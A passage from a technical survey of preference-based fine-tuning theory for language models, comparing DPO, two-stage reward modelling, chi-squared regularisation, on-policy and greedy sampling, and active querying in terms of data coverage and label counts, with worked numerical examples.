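Computation is a more serious obstacle for language models. Zhan and colleagues note that searching for the policy with the best worst case is hard in general, and propose an approximation that turns the confidence set into a penalty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao say their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy plays a similar role, and later work has tested this.

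### Why coverage of each step is not enough

Zhan and colleagues proved that per-step coverage can be too weak when annotators compare complete responses. This remains true even if the hidden reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps.

An example with two-part responses shows why. The first part is X or X′, the second is Y or Y′, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the parts. Suppose half the responses in the data are XY′ and the other half are X′Y. Each part then appears half the time, so if the state does not record the first part, the per-step coefficient for a policy that always gives XY is 2. In one world, X and Y are worth 1 each and X′ and Y′ are worth 0. In another, these values are reversed. XY′ and X′Y have a total reward of 1 in both worlds, so annotators prefer each of them half the time, and no number of labels can show which world is real. Yet XY is the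 best response in the first world and the worst in the second. Any policy falls at least 1 point short of the best response in one of the two worlds. A separate score for each part would immediately show which world is real.

Zhan and colleagues found that a different kind of label avoids this problem. An annotator looks at one state and two possible actions, and judges which would lead to the better result if the best policy took over afterwards. Coverage of individual states and actions is then enough, even without pessimism, as long as the best action rarely beats another by only a small margin. Across the dataset, one of the two compared actions must also range over all the options. For text, annotators would have to compare single tokens by imagining the best possible continuation of each, which is much harder than comparing two finished answers.

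### Fresh responses without fresh labels

A policy can train on new responses even when the set of labels is fixed. Song and colleagues compared DPO with the two-stage method, using the same labelled pairs for both. The "online data" in their paper's title are the responses that the policy generates in the second stage. The reward model scores these responses, and no annotator sees them.

The KL penalty is an average over the current policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it accurately only by sampling from that policy. DPO's loss includes π_ref only for responses in the dataset, so it does not directly limit the probability of other responses.

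Song and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three responses, of which π_ref produces only the first two. Suppose the reward implied by the DPO policy is too low by 0.01 for both of them, and β is 0.05. Each of the two then has e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of its correct probability, and the missing 18% goes to the third response. The difference in reward between the first two is still correct, so the policy predicts the labels perfectly. But because π_ref never produces the third response, the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, and its value under the penalised objective is minus infinity.

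A DPO policy with a small reward error on the data is guaranteed to have a small performance gap only under global, or all-policy, coverage. The two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it with a KL penalty, needs only KL-ball coverage, meaning coverage of policies within a bounded KL divergence of π_ref. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the optimised policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β. This is because the policy must do at least as well as π_ref on the penalised objective and can gain at most 2R′ in fitted reward, so its penalty, β times the divergence, is at most 2R′.

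This result means that, without global coverage, some policy can fit the data well and still be very bad. DPO does not always fail in this setting, because optimisation might find a better policy. The two-stage method also needs the bound on the reward model. If the fitted reward of an unseen response could be infinite, the method could fail in the same way, though developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. Even with bounded rewards, the KL-ball coefficient can be huge, because with R′ = 1 and β = 0.05 the bound on the KL divergence is 40.

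Song and colleagues also combined the two approaches in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on the fixed labels with the DPO loss and uses new, unlabelled responses to estimate the KL penalty. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, a HyPO model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from π_ref was 49, against 69 for DPO. The results for general chat were more mixed. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO scored 8.09 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.75, but the starting model had already scored 8.10.

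### Chi-squared regularisation

The KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that always gives a response to which π_ref assigns probability 0.0001 has a KL divergence from π_ref of log(10,000), or about 9.2. But the fitted reward's error on that response can be √10,000 = 100 times its root mean square error on the data. The penalty is too small to offset such an error unless β is large, and a large β keeps the policy close to π_ref everywhere.

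Huang and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, this divergence is the average probability ratio under the policy:

C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

This is a concentrability coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest one. If s is the root mean square error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from π_ref, the error for a policy π is at most of order s√C_π. For any positive β,

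s√C_π ≤ βC_π + s²/(4β).

A penalty of βC_π thus cancels the part of the error that depends on how badly the data cover the learned policy. The remaining s²/(4β) does not depend on coverage. For the best policy, the penalty works in the other direction and makes it look worse than it is by βC_*, where C_* is its average ratio. The total gap, measured in reward without any penalty, is therefore of order

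s√C_* + βC_* + s²/β.

Setting β = s/√C_* makes all three terms equal to s√C_*, which is a single-policy guarantee. But nobody knows C_* in advance, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the ideal β from the data. Setting β in proportion to s does not require knowing C_*, though the guarantee then contains C_* instead of √C_*.

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) needs only a small change to DPO. It replaces log z in the DPO loss, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, with z + log z, and it clips large differences. It uses the same fixed labels and generates no new responses. Under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, the best policy can make a response at most 1 + R_max/β times as likely as π_ref does, up to a constant factor. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 21, compared with 490 million under the KL penalty alone.

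Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, two risky responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a bad response otherwise. The safe response has reward 0.5 and the bad one 0. One risky response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner is not told which. With n = 1,000 labelled pairs, the chance that neither risky response appears in the data is about 14%. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, and β is 0.05, the DPO policy gives the risky response with reward 0 about 96% of the time. The χPO policy gives it about 0.5% of the time and the safe response about 99%.

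A larger β would help DPO in this case. At β = 0.15, DPO would give the safe response about 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues constructed a more complex problem in which no choice of β gives DPO a good guarantee.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data with the common β = 0.05, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. With weaker regularisation (β = 0.005), the win rates after one pass were 50.6% for χPO and only 14.7% for DPO. In this experiment, the main benefit of χPO was that its win rate fell much less than DPO's under long training or weak regularisation.

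These single-policy guarantees depend on the Bradley-Terry model. When preferences can be cyclic, there may be no single best response, and a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering such a policy are not enough to find one, because the learner also needs evidence about other policies to know that none of them beats it. They describe two problems that differ only in the true preferences, each with a single-policy coefficient of at most 2, and show that every method has a constant error on at least one of them, however many labels it has.

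### Faster rates with a penalised objective

In the guarantees above, the number of labels grows with 1/ε², where ε is the target error. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with numerical rewards, the number needs to grow only with 1/ε under single-policy coverage if the gap includes the KL penalty. The paper also extends the analysis to comparisons.

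The improvement comes from the shape of the penalised objective, which curves downwards around its maximum. A small error in the policy therefore costs an amount proportional to the square of the error:

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[(r̂ − r)²].

The average is over the responses of some policy between π* and π̂. Earlier work could bound the error under this unknown policy only by assuming all-policy coverage. Zhao and colleagues instead used a pessimistic estimate r̂ that never exceeds the true reward. Moving from π* towards π̂ then shifts probability away from the responses that r̂ underestimates most, so the mean squared error is largest at π*, and coverage of π* is enough to bound it.

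The number of labels needed is of order D² · log(N)/(βε), where N measures the size of the reward class and D² is a single-policy coefficient. For each response of π*, D² measures how far two candidate rewards could disagree about it relative to their average disagreement on the data. The new rate is better than 1/ε² when ε is smaller than β. For β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 2,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000, before the other factors. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound in which the whole-response coefficient C multiplies the number of samples. The faster rate therefore reduces the number of labels needed for high precision, but poor coverage still increases it. D² and C are different measures, however, and the upper and lower bounds do not match exactly.

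Zhao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty and obtained a 1/ε rate with no coverage coefficient, even without pessimism. This is consistent with the result of Huang and colleagues because the two papers measure different gaps. Zhao and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best policy under the penalised objective, and the chi-squared penalty is strong enough to keep both near π_ref. Huang and colleagues compare rewards alone, so a policy that stays near π_ref and misses a much better response has a large gap. A bound without a coverage coefficient is useful only if the developer wants to maximise the penalised objective itself.

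### The cost of sampling only from the reference policy

Kim and colleagues proved that, for any method that learns only from pairs drawn from π_ref, the worst-case error in the estimated policy parameters cannot fall faster than about √(C/n), where C measures feature coverage, apart from factors that depend on the number of parameters. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels.

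The proof uses a target policy that gives all responses with similar probability and a reference policy that nearly always gives the same one. Suppose there are ten responses, and π_ref gives the first e¹⁰ times as often as each of the others. It then gives the first about 99.96% of the time and each of the others about 0.0045% of the time, while the target policy gives each response about 10% of the time. Fewer than one pair in a thousand contains two different responses. The rest compare a response with itself, so they contain no information about the rewards. The learner has to estimate nine reward differences from the few remaining pairs, so n labels are about as informative as n/C labels from a well-spread policy.

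Under some measures of parameter error, the hardest case has one very common response, one very rare response, and the rest in between. In that case, only the rare response is hard to learn about, and the bound depends less on the number of parameters.

Earlier lower bounds by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues concerned the number of samples a learner needs before it is likely to see the best response. Kim and colleagues show that poor coverage still slows learning after that point, because C multiplies the number of labels needed for each further gain in accuracy. This is compatible with the faster rate of Zhao and colleagues. When an objective curves around its maximum, a parameter error of √(C/n) produces a gap of order C/n, and Kim and colleagues' lower bound for the KL divergence from the target policy has the same form when n is large enough.

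The bound applies to pessimistic methods and to methods that generate unlabelled responses, since neither adds information about the true reward. On-policy sampling can avoid the full factor of C for each gain in accuracy because later labels come from an improved policy. If developers draw the fixed responses from another model, C measures that model's coverage instead, so a fixed dataset from a more varied source can need far fewer labels.

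## The case for sampling from the current policy

On-policy sampling doesn't require an estimate of the learner's uncertainty or a rule for choosing pairs. The argument for it is that a better policy also produces more informative comparisons, so collecting fresh labels brings most of the benefit without a deliberate search for information.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and π_ref gives the better one with probability 0.0001. The better response's reward is higher by 0.92, and β is 0.1. The best policy under the penalised objective then gives each response half the time. A label is informative only if the pair contains both responses, which happens about once in 5,000 pairs from π_ref, so a first batch of 500,000 pairs contains about 100 informative labels. These are enough to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of about 0.22. If the estimate is within one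 standard error of the true difference, the new policy gives the better response between 10% and 90% of the time, and at least 18% of its pairs contain both responses. A second batch of 10,000 pairs, sampled from the new policy, then yields at least 1,800 informative labels. Collecting that many from π_ref would take about 9 million pairs.

### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues call this effect the coverage improvement principle. They proved it for linear softmax policies, which have the form

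π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θᵀφ(x,y)).

Here φ(x,y) is the response's feature vector, as before, θ is the vector of d weights the learner has to find, and ∝ means equal up to a normalising constant. The reference policy has θ = 0, and the target policy π* has weights θ* within a distance R of zero.

In each round, the learner samples n labelled pairs from its current policy and fits a new policy to them with the DPO loss. The analysis tracks the distance between the learner's weights and θ*. Let C(r) be the largest feature-covariance coefficient, for covering π*, among policies whose weights are within distance r of θ*. Then C(0) = 1 and C(r) ≤ e^(2r).

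If each direction of feature space counts in proportion to the features' variance under the current policy, the squared error in the weights is of order d/(β²n). The variance under π* is at most C(r) times as large, so weighting the error by the target's variance instead multiplies it by at most C(r). Finally, if the features vary by at least λ in every direction under π*, the squared distance after the round is at most of order

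C(r) · d/(λβ²n).

A shorter distance means a smaller C(r) in the next round, so the same number of labels then reduces the distance further.

Suppose R is 5, β is 1/R, and C(r) grows exponentially from 1 at distance 0 to 10,000 at distance 5. If we leave out d/λ and the other constants, one round takes the learner from distance r to distance R√(C(r)/n). The table shows the results for three batches of 50,000 labels.

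| Batch | Distance before | C(r) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 62 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.026 |

If all 150,000 labels came from π_ref, the same rule would give a final distance of 1.3.

### How many labels on-policy sampling needs

The main theorem of Kim and colleagues covers K rounds of n labels each. Let C stand for C(R), and let q be any number between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy π̂ with weights θ̂ satisfies

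KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ max(e²ξ/β², R²q^(2K)),

where ξ = [52 · e^(4βR) · d/(λq²n)] · log(9βRKn/δ).

The batch size n must be large enough to bring ξ below a constant times 1/C. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that π* has the linear softmax form, that λ is positive, that R and √C are at least of order 1/β, and that C(r) grows in a regular way. The last condition is mild, because a learner can always use the upper bound e^(2r) in place of C(r).

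The term R²q^(2K) shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The other term shrinks as 1/n and does not contain C, whereas the lower bound for fixed sampling contains C however large n is.

To compare the total number of labels each method needs, Kim and colleagues assume that β is about 1/R, which keeps the hidden rewards within a fixed range, and that d grows no faster than a power of R. Fixed sampling then needs at least about C/ε² labels to reduce the distance to ε. On-policy sampling needs about log(R/ε) rounds and a total number of labels on the order of R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. The next table gives these label counts for C = 10,000 and R = 5, omitting constants and further logarithms.

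| Target distance ε | Fixed sampling | On-policy sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

Both methods need about C labels before they learn anything useful, so on-policy sampling has an advantage only when developers want a precise answer. A distance of 0.1 is already fairly precise, since it keeps the KL divergence from π* below 0.01. The gap under the penalised objective is β times that divergence, so it is at most 0.002 when β is 0.2.

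Real label counts could be very different from these. With βR = 1, the constant 52 · e^(4βR) is about 2,800, and d/λ is at least of order d², because the features cannot vary strongly in many directions at once. With βR = 3, the exponential factor alone is about 160,000. The theorem is better evidence about how the number of labels depends on C and ε than about how many labels are needed in practice. On-policy DPO also beat DPO on fixed data in Kim and colleagues' experiments with language models.

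They also found that equal batches waste labels. The batch needed to shrink the distance by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r². In the example above, this ratio is 400 at distance 5, about 6 at distance 1, and 120 at distance 0.1. The learner therefore needs the most labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when it must be precise. If C(r) grows fast enough, using shrinking batches followed by one large final batch removes the logarithmic factor, and the total number of labels is roughly the sum of the first and last batches.

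Each update must keep the original π_ref in its penalty. Some methods measure the penalty from the previous round's policy instead, and Kim and colleagues point out that the effect then compounds. After K perfect rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Kr/β), as if β were K times smaller. Five rounds at β = 0.2 would be equivalent to one round at β = 0.04, and with enough rounds the policy would give only the highest-reward response.

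### Sampling in two stages

A learner may not need many rounds of data collection. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that changes its sampling policy only once. The method collects m labels on pairs from π_ref, fits a reward, and computes the best policy for that reward. It then collects n more labels on pairs from this new policy, refits the reward on all the data, and returns the best policy for the refitted reward.

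Under their assumptions, a gap of order ε under the penalised objective requires

m of order D²/β² and n of order 1/(βε),

apart from factors for the size of the reward class and the range of rewards. The coefficient D² is defined much as in the faster rates for fixed data, except that it covers every response and not only those of π*. In this bound, coverage affects only the first stage. When D² multiplies the whole cost, as in the corresponding bounds for fixed data, the total is of order D²/(βε).

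With D² = 10,000, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the two-stage method needs about 250,000 labels in the first stage and 500 in the second, while the multiplied label count is 5 million. If ε falls to 0.001, the second stage grows to 5,000 labels and the multiplied count to 50 million. The method saves labels only when ε is smaller than β.

The first stage only needs to fit the reward to within β on every response. An error of that size changes exp(r/β) by a factor of at most e. The intermediate and final policies can each be off by this factor, and so can their normalising constants, so the ratio between the two policies is at most e⁴, or about 55. The second batch therefore covers the final policy with a coefficient of at most e⁴, however badly π_ref covered it.

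D² has to be a global coefficient because the accuracy requirement applies to every response. With only KL-ball coverage, Zhao and colleagues obtained a bound in which the coefficient again multiplies the entire sample requirement, and they left open whether a better analysis could avoid this. Shared features can keep D² moderate even when some responses are extremely rare, but if each response has its own unrelated reward, D² is about one divided by the smallest response probability under π_ref.

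The paper also contains a lower bound that strengthens the case against elaborate query selection. For small ε, every algorithm, including one that chooses its pairs actively, needs at least on the order of 1/(βε) labels, times the logarithm of the size of the reward class, on some problem where coverage is already good. If the second stage already uses close to the minimum number of labels, an active method can save many labels only in the first.

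The paper's experiment is small, with five responses and ten-dimensional features. For the same total number of labels, splitting them equally between π_ref and the intermediate policy gave a much smaller gap than drawing them all from π_ref.

### Why a higher value brings better coverage

The results above measure a policy by its weights or its reward errors, neither of which developers can observe. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, related coverage to something they can estimate, the policy's value under the penalised objective. They measure how well π covers π* by the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over the responses of π*, and proved that

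average ratio ≤ 1 + κ · [J_β(π*) − J_β(π)]/β.

As the gap approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1. Responses from a good policy are then close to ideal data for learning the best one, so a learner that samples from its best current policy gets better data as that policy improves.

This depends on the KL penalty. Suppose there is no penalty, one response has the highest reward, and ten others have rewards lower by 0.01. A policy that always gives the same one of those ten is only 0.01 below optimal, but it never produces the best response, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. With β = 0.5 and a π_ref that gives the policy's chosen response 10% of the time, the policy's penalty is 0.5 × log(10), or about 1.15. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this makes the policy worse than π_ref, so it is no longer near-optimal.

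The bound is weak when β is small, because κ is roughly e^(2R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.5, κ is about 58, and a policy with a gap of 0.01 has an average ratio of at most 2.2. For β = 0.1, κ is about 490 million, and the gap would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the bound to give a ratio of 2. The inequality therefore does not show that a good policy covers the optimum at the values of β common in practice, although it may well do so.

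Huang and colleagues then combined the inequality with a pessimistic method for fixed data. An online learner collects T labels, and the pessimistic method then learns a policy from all of them. If the learner's average regret tends to zero, the coverage coefficient of its data tends to 1, and the gap of the returned policy eventually shrinks like 1/√T, with no factor for the number of responses or the coverage of π_ref. However, the online learner must first achieve low regret, and their example algorithm, XPO, has an exploration bonus.

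Huang and colleagues also propose a way to start from better data. Developers often have reward models from related tasks or other languages, and can train a policy on each. Because a policy's value bounds its coverage, they sample from the policy with the highest estimated value, and switch to the learner's own policy when its estimated value exceeds the others'.

### Greedy sampling

In bandit theory, a learner that always acts on its current estimates can get stuck on a poor option, so standard algorithms add a bonus for options they have rarely tried. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that a KL penalty can make the bonus unnecessary. Their learner fits a reward to all the labels so far and computes the best penalised policy for it. It draws one response from that policy and the other from π_ref, then refits after each label. The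 method is greedy because it uses the fitted reward without a bonus, though the policy itself remains random.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret under the penalised objective is at most of order

e^(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate rewards. The eluder dimension d_E measures how often a new pair can reveal differences between candidates that earlier pairs did not. The regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. Earlier methods with an exploration bonus achieved the same growth, but they had to compute confidence bounds, which is expensive for large models. Wu and colleagues also proved a logarithmic bound for general preferences, which may be cyclic.

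Greedy sampling works because the penalty provides some exploration. Every candidate optimal policy gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under π_ref, so the learner never completely stops trying a response that π_ref produces. This guarantees substantial exploration at β = 1, where a response can be at most 2.7 times less likely than under π_ref, but far less at β = 0.1, where it can be about 22,000 times less likely.

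In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six responses, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, and the curves had nearly the same shape. The simulations used β = 1, where their theory predicts little difference, so they don't test small β.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtained a stronger result for an easier goal. The developer uses the fitted reward only to pick the top-ranked response, and loss is measured as the reward given up by that choice. The random policy still collects the data. Under Kang's assumptions, the expected total loss stays below a constant however many rounds there are. This is because errors in the fitted reward add no loss when the right response is ranked first, and the chance of ranking another response first shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

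The main assumption is that, for every candidate reward function, the best response beats every other one by at least a fixed margin. This is hard to accept for text, where changing one comma produces a different response of almost the same quality. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with 1/β. Kang proves that the expected loss shrinks exponentially under fixed sampling too, so his result helps explain why simple methods work but gives no reason to prefer on-policy data. In his simulations, the total loss stops growing after about 100 rounds, but they again use six responses that π_ref produces with equal probability, so coverage was never a problem.

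### Adding new labels to old ones

Many developers already have a preference dataset. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines such a dataset with new labels. In each round, the learner draws one response from the current policy and another from a second sampling policy, which may be a mixture of earlier policies. It obtains a preference label for the pair, adds a random sample of old pairs, and updates the policy on all the data together. The hybrid method of Song and colleagues has almost the same name, but its new responses are unlabeled.

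With linear rewards in d features, the gap after T new labels is of order √(d · d_hyb/T), apart from factors for the reward range. Here d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the old data cover too poorly, which is at most d. If d is 100 and the old data cover all but 10 directions, the learner needs about a tenth as many new labels as it would if the old data covered none. Old data with only bad responses still help if the comparisons reveal the value of a feature that good responses share.

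Bose and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order √(d²/T) for learning from only fixed data and for learning only online. Their hybrid method beats these bounds whenever d_hyb is much smaller than d. But this compares bounds for the hardest problems with a result that depends, through d_hyb, on the particular dataset. If the old data are bad enough, d_hyb equals d and the advantage disappears.

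Bose and colleagues tested their hybrid method on an artificial problem with 500 responses and 100 features, starting from 500 old pairs drawn from π_ref. Methods that used only the old pairs ended with a large gap. The hybrid method reached a smaller gap than online DPO for the same total number of labels, counting the old pairs in its total. This supports keeping old data, but it is weaker evidence for plain on-policy sampling, because the hybrid method's training loss includes an exploration bonus.

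### When the better response never appears

On-policy sampling has an obvious weakness, which is that it can learn only from responses the current policy produces. Xie and colleagues proved that this can make it fail for a very long time, even with just two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which every policy that online DPO produces has a gap of at least 1/8 for up to

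½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. The probability of this failure does not shrink as β does. At β = 0.01, the formula gives about 134,000 rounds.

The reference policy in the proof rarely gives the better response. If it does so with probability e^(−12.5), or about once in 268,000 responses, a learner that draws two responses per round has a 37% chance of never seeing the better one in 134,000 rounds. Until it appears, every pair compares the worse response with itself. The labels then contain no information, and the DPO loss is the same for every policy, so minimizing it does not favor any policy over π_ref. Yet if the better response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the best policy with β = 0.01 gives the better response almost every time.

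How serious this is depends heavily on β, which Kim and colleagues say usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula gives 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 260 at β = 0.02, both manageable in practice. Below 0.01, the number quickly becomes impossibly large, reaching about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

Xie and colleagues also warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even when π_ref has good coverage. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equally often, their true reward difference is 1, and β is 0.05. The first label that compares the two different responses is wrong 27% of the time. If it is wrong, a learner that updates after every label and allows reward differences of up to 1 estimates that the worse response is better by 1. Its next policy gives the better response with probability e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. Nearly all later pairs then compare the worse response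 with itself, so the learner may never get the labels that would correct the mistake. Large batches make such an early error unlikely. Another remedy is to draw one of the two responses from π_ref, as both XPO and the greedy method of Wu and colleagues do.

### Paying for coverage once

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO converges exponentially fast, while Xie and colleagues give a counterexample in which it fails for exponentially many rounds. These results are consistent because they describe different stages of learning. The theorem applies only if each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to C, which can itself be exponential in 1/β. The counterexample concerns a learner that has not yet collected that many labels. Kim and colleagues accept that about C labels are unavoidable for a learner that starts by sampling from π_ref.

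Both stages appear in the example at the start of this section. The first batch of 500,000 pairs was enough for the learner to improve its policy, and later pairs were about a thousand times more informative. If the first batch had contained only 1,000 pairs, there would have been an 82% chance that no pair contained both responses. The second batch would then have come from the same policy as the first, and the learner would have gained nothing by updating.

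On-policy sampling therefore makes coverage an additive term in the sample requirement instead of a multiplier. The learner needs roughly C samples to get started, then about R²/ε² more to reach accuracy ε. The two-stage bound has the same structure, with D²/β² as the initial term. The greedy bound is less favourable because its factor of e^(1/β) multiplies the regret at every stage.

The number of labels the learner needs at the start depends on its initial policy and need not reflect how hard the problem is. In the counterexample, sampling each of the two responses half the time would give a concentrability coefficient of at most 2, and a few dozen labels would probably show which response is better. Xie and colleagues point out that online DPO can need a number of labels exponential in 1/β even in such a case. Their algorithm, XPO, tries to avoid this by pushing the policy towards responses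 it has not yet tried. With text, though, it isn't possible to list every response in advance and sample each often enough, so an active learner has to work out which untried responses are worth labelling.

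## The case for querying the most uncertain comparisons

When rewards are linear in known features, a learner can calculate which comparisons have the most uncertain reward differences before anyone labels them. If it always queries those comparisons, the bound on the suboptimality gap no longer depends on the concentrability coefficient.

### The uncertainty of a comparison

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, let z = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂) be the difference between their features. Their reward difference is θᵀz, so a label on the pair is a noisy measurement of the weights θ in the direction z. Before round t, the information matrix is

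V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} z_s z_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the pairs labelled so far, and λ is a positive constant that keeps V_t invertible. The uncertainty of a pair is

U_t(z) = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z).

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the learner has 99 labels, all on pairs with z = (1, 0). V_t then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another pair with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

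Standard results for logistic regression turn this number into a limit on the reward error. With high probability,

|θ̂ᵀz − θ*ᵀz| ≤ b · U_t(z) for every pair,

where θ̂ are the fitted weights and θ* the true ones. The multiplier b is of order √d, apart from logarithms and a factor for the flatness of the sigmoid.

### How the coefficient drops out

Suppose λ = 1 and every z has length at most 1. In each round t, the learner searches all prompts and response pairs and queries the pair with the largest uncertainty, written U_t without an argument. No other pair is more uncertain in that round, so any upper bound on U_t applies to every pair.

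The elliptical potential lemma provides such a limit. Adding z zᵀ to V_t multiplies the matrix's determinant by 1 + U_t². The determinant starts at 1, so after T queries

det V_{T+1} = (1 + U₁²)(1 + U₂²) ⋯ (1 + U_T²).

The determinant is also the product of the matrix's d eigenvalues. These add up to at most d + T, because each query adds at most 1 to their sum. A product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that U² ≤ 2 log(1 + U²) whenever U is at most 1, gives

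U₁² + U₂² + … + U_T² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

The sum grows only logarithmically with T, so the learner soon runs out of very uncertain pairs to query. A new label can never raise a pair's uncertainty, so the largest uncertainty left at the end is no greater than any of U₁, …, U_T. Its square is therefore at most their average square:

largest U_{T+1}(z) ≤ √(2d log(1 + T/d)/T).

With ten features, this limit is 0.30 after 1,000 queries and 0.043 after 100,000.

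For each prompt, let the learner return the response ŷ with the highest fitted reward, and let z be the features of the best response minus those of ŷ. The fitted reward of ŷ is at least as high as that of the best response, so θ̂ᵀz is at most zero, and

gap = θ*ᵀz ≤ (θ* − θ̂)ᵀz ≤ b · U_{T+1}(z).

Since b is of order √d, the gap falls roughly as d/√T, ignoring logarithmic terms and the sigmoid factor. The bound holds for every prompt and contains no ratio to π_ref.

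The elliptical potential lemma also applies to pairs drawn from π_ref, so their total uncertainty grows just as slowly. But under fixed sampling, uncertainty can be near zero on the pairs in the data and still be very large on the pair that determines which response is best. The concentrability coefficient measures how large this gap can be. If the learner instead queries the most uncertain pair, the pair it labels is always at least as uncertain as the deciding one, so a bound on the uncertainty of the labeled pairs also covers the deciding pair.

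### When the reference policy rarely shows the needed direction

Suppose each pair differs in exactly one of ten features, and one of these features determines whether the best response beats its closest rival. If a pair from π_ref differs in that feature with probability p, then about pT of T labels are useful. The uncertainty in that direction is about 1/√(1 + pT), so the error falls only as 1/√(pT). An active learner cycles through the ten directions, giving each a tenth of its labels. The table shows how many labels each learner needs to reduce the uncertainty in the deciding direction to 0.1.

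| Probability p under π_ref | Fixed sampling | Active querying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 990 |
| 0.0001 | 990,000 | 990 |
| 0.00000001 | 9.9 billion | 990 |

If the useful pairs are those containing one rare response, the probability p of drawing a useful pair is about twice that response's probability, so 1/p is about half the concentrability coefficient. Active querying replaces 1/p with d, the number of directions. This helps a great deal when the deciding direction is very rare under π_ref, but not when π_ref already samples every direction reasonably often.

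These numbers depend on the learner being able to show annotators any response. If it can choose only among responses that π_ref has generated, an active learner, like a passive one, gets no feedback on responses missing from that pool.

### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO):

1. Fit the reward weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
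2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest uncertainty.
3. Choose the prompt whose pair is most uncertain, and obtain one label for that pair.
4. After T labels, average the weights fitted in all the rounds, and return the response with the highest reward under this average for each prompt.

Unlike V_t, APO's information matrix multiplies each z zᵀ by the slope of the sigmoid at the estimated reward difference, because a label is more informative when the two responses have similar estimated rewards. A pair with an estimated difference of 0 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a difference of 3 gets about 0.045. These weights change with every new estimate, so a pair's uncertainty can rise from one round to the next, and the argument about the final round no longer works. Averaging the estimates solves this problem, because the gap is then at most the average of b · U_t(z)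 over all rounds, and in each round the queried pair was at least as uncertain as z.

Their Theorem 4.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap on the worst prompt is at most of order

S^(3/2) · √(d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)) · √(κd · log(1 + T/(λκd))/T),

where S limits the length of θ* and κ is the curvature factor, one divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Apart from S, κ and the logarithms, this is d/√T again. The number of prompts and the number of responses do not appear. The theorem concerns reward alone, with no KL penalty, so the returned policy can be as far from π_ref as the labels justify. Das and colleagues use a λ smaller than the derivation above allows, which lets the first few uncertainties exceed 1, but the extra amount stops growing as T increases.

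The method also extends to preferences that no reward function describes, as long as each prompt has a response that beats any other at least half the time. The learner keeps every preference function that fits the labels well, and measures a pair's uncertainty by the largest disagreement between these functions about which response would win. It discards responses that are clearly worse than another, and stops querying a prompt once only one remains. The gap, measured as the best response's chance of beating the returned one minus one half, falls as √(d_E · log(N)/T), where N is the number of candidate functions and d_E is again their eluder dimension.

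### Does random prompt selection fail?

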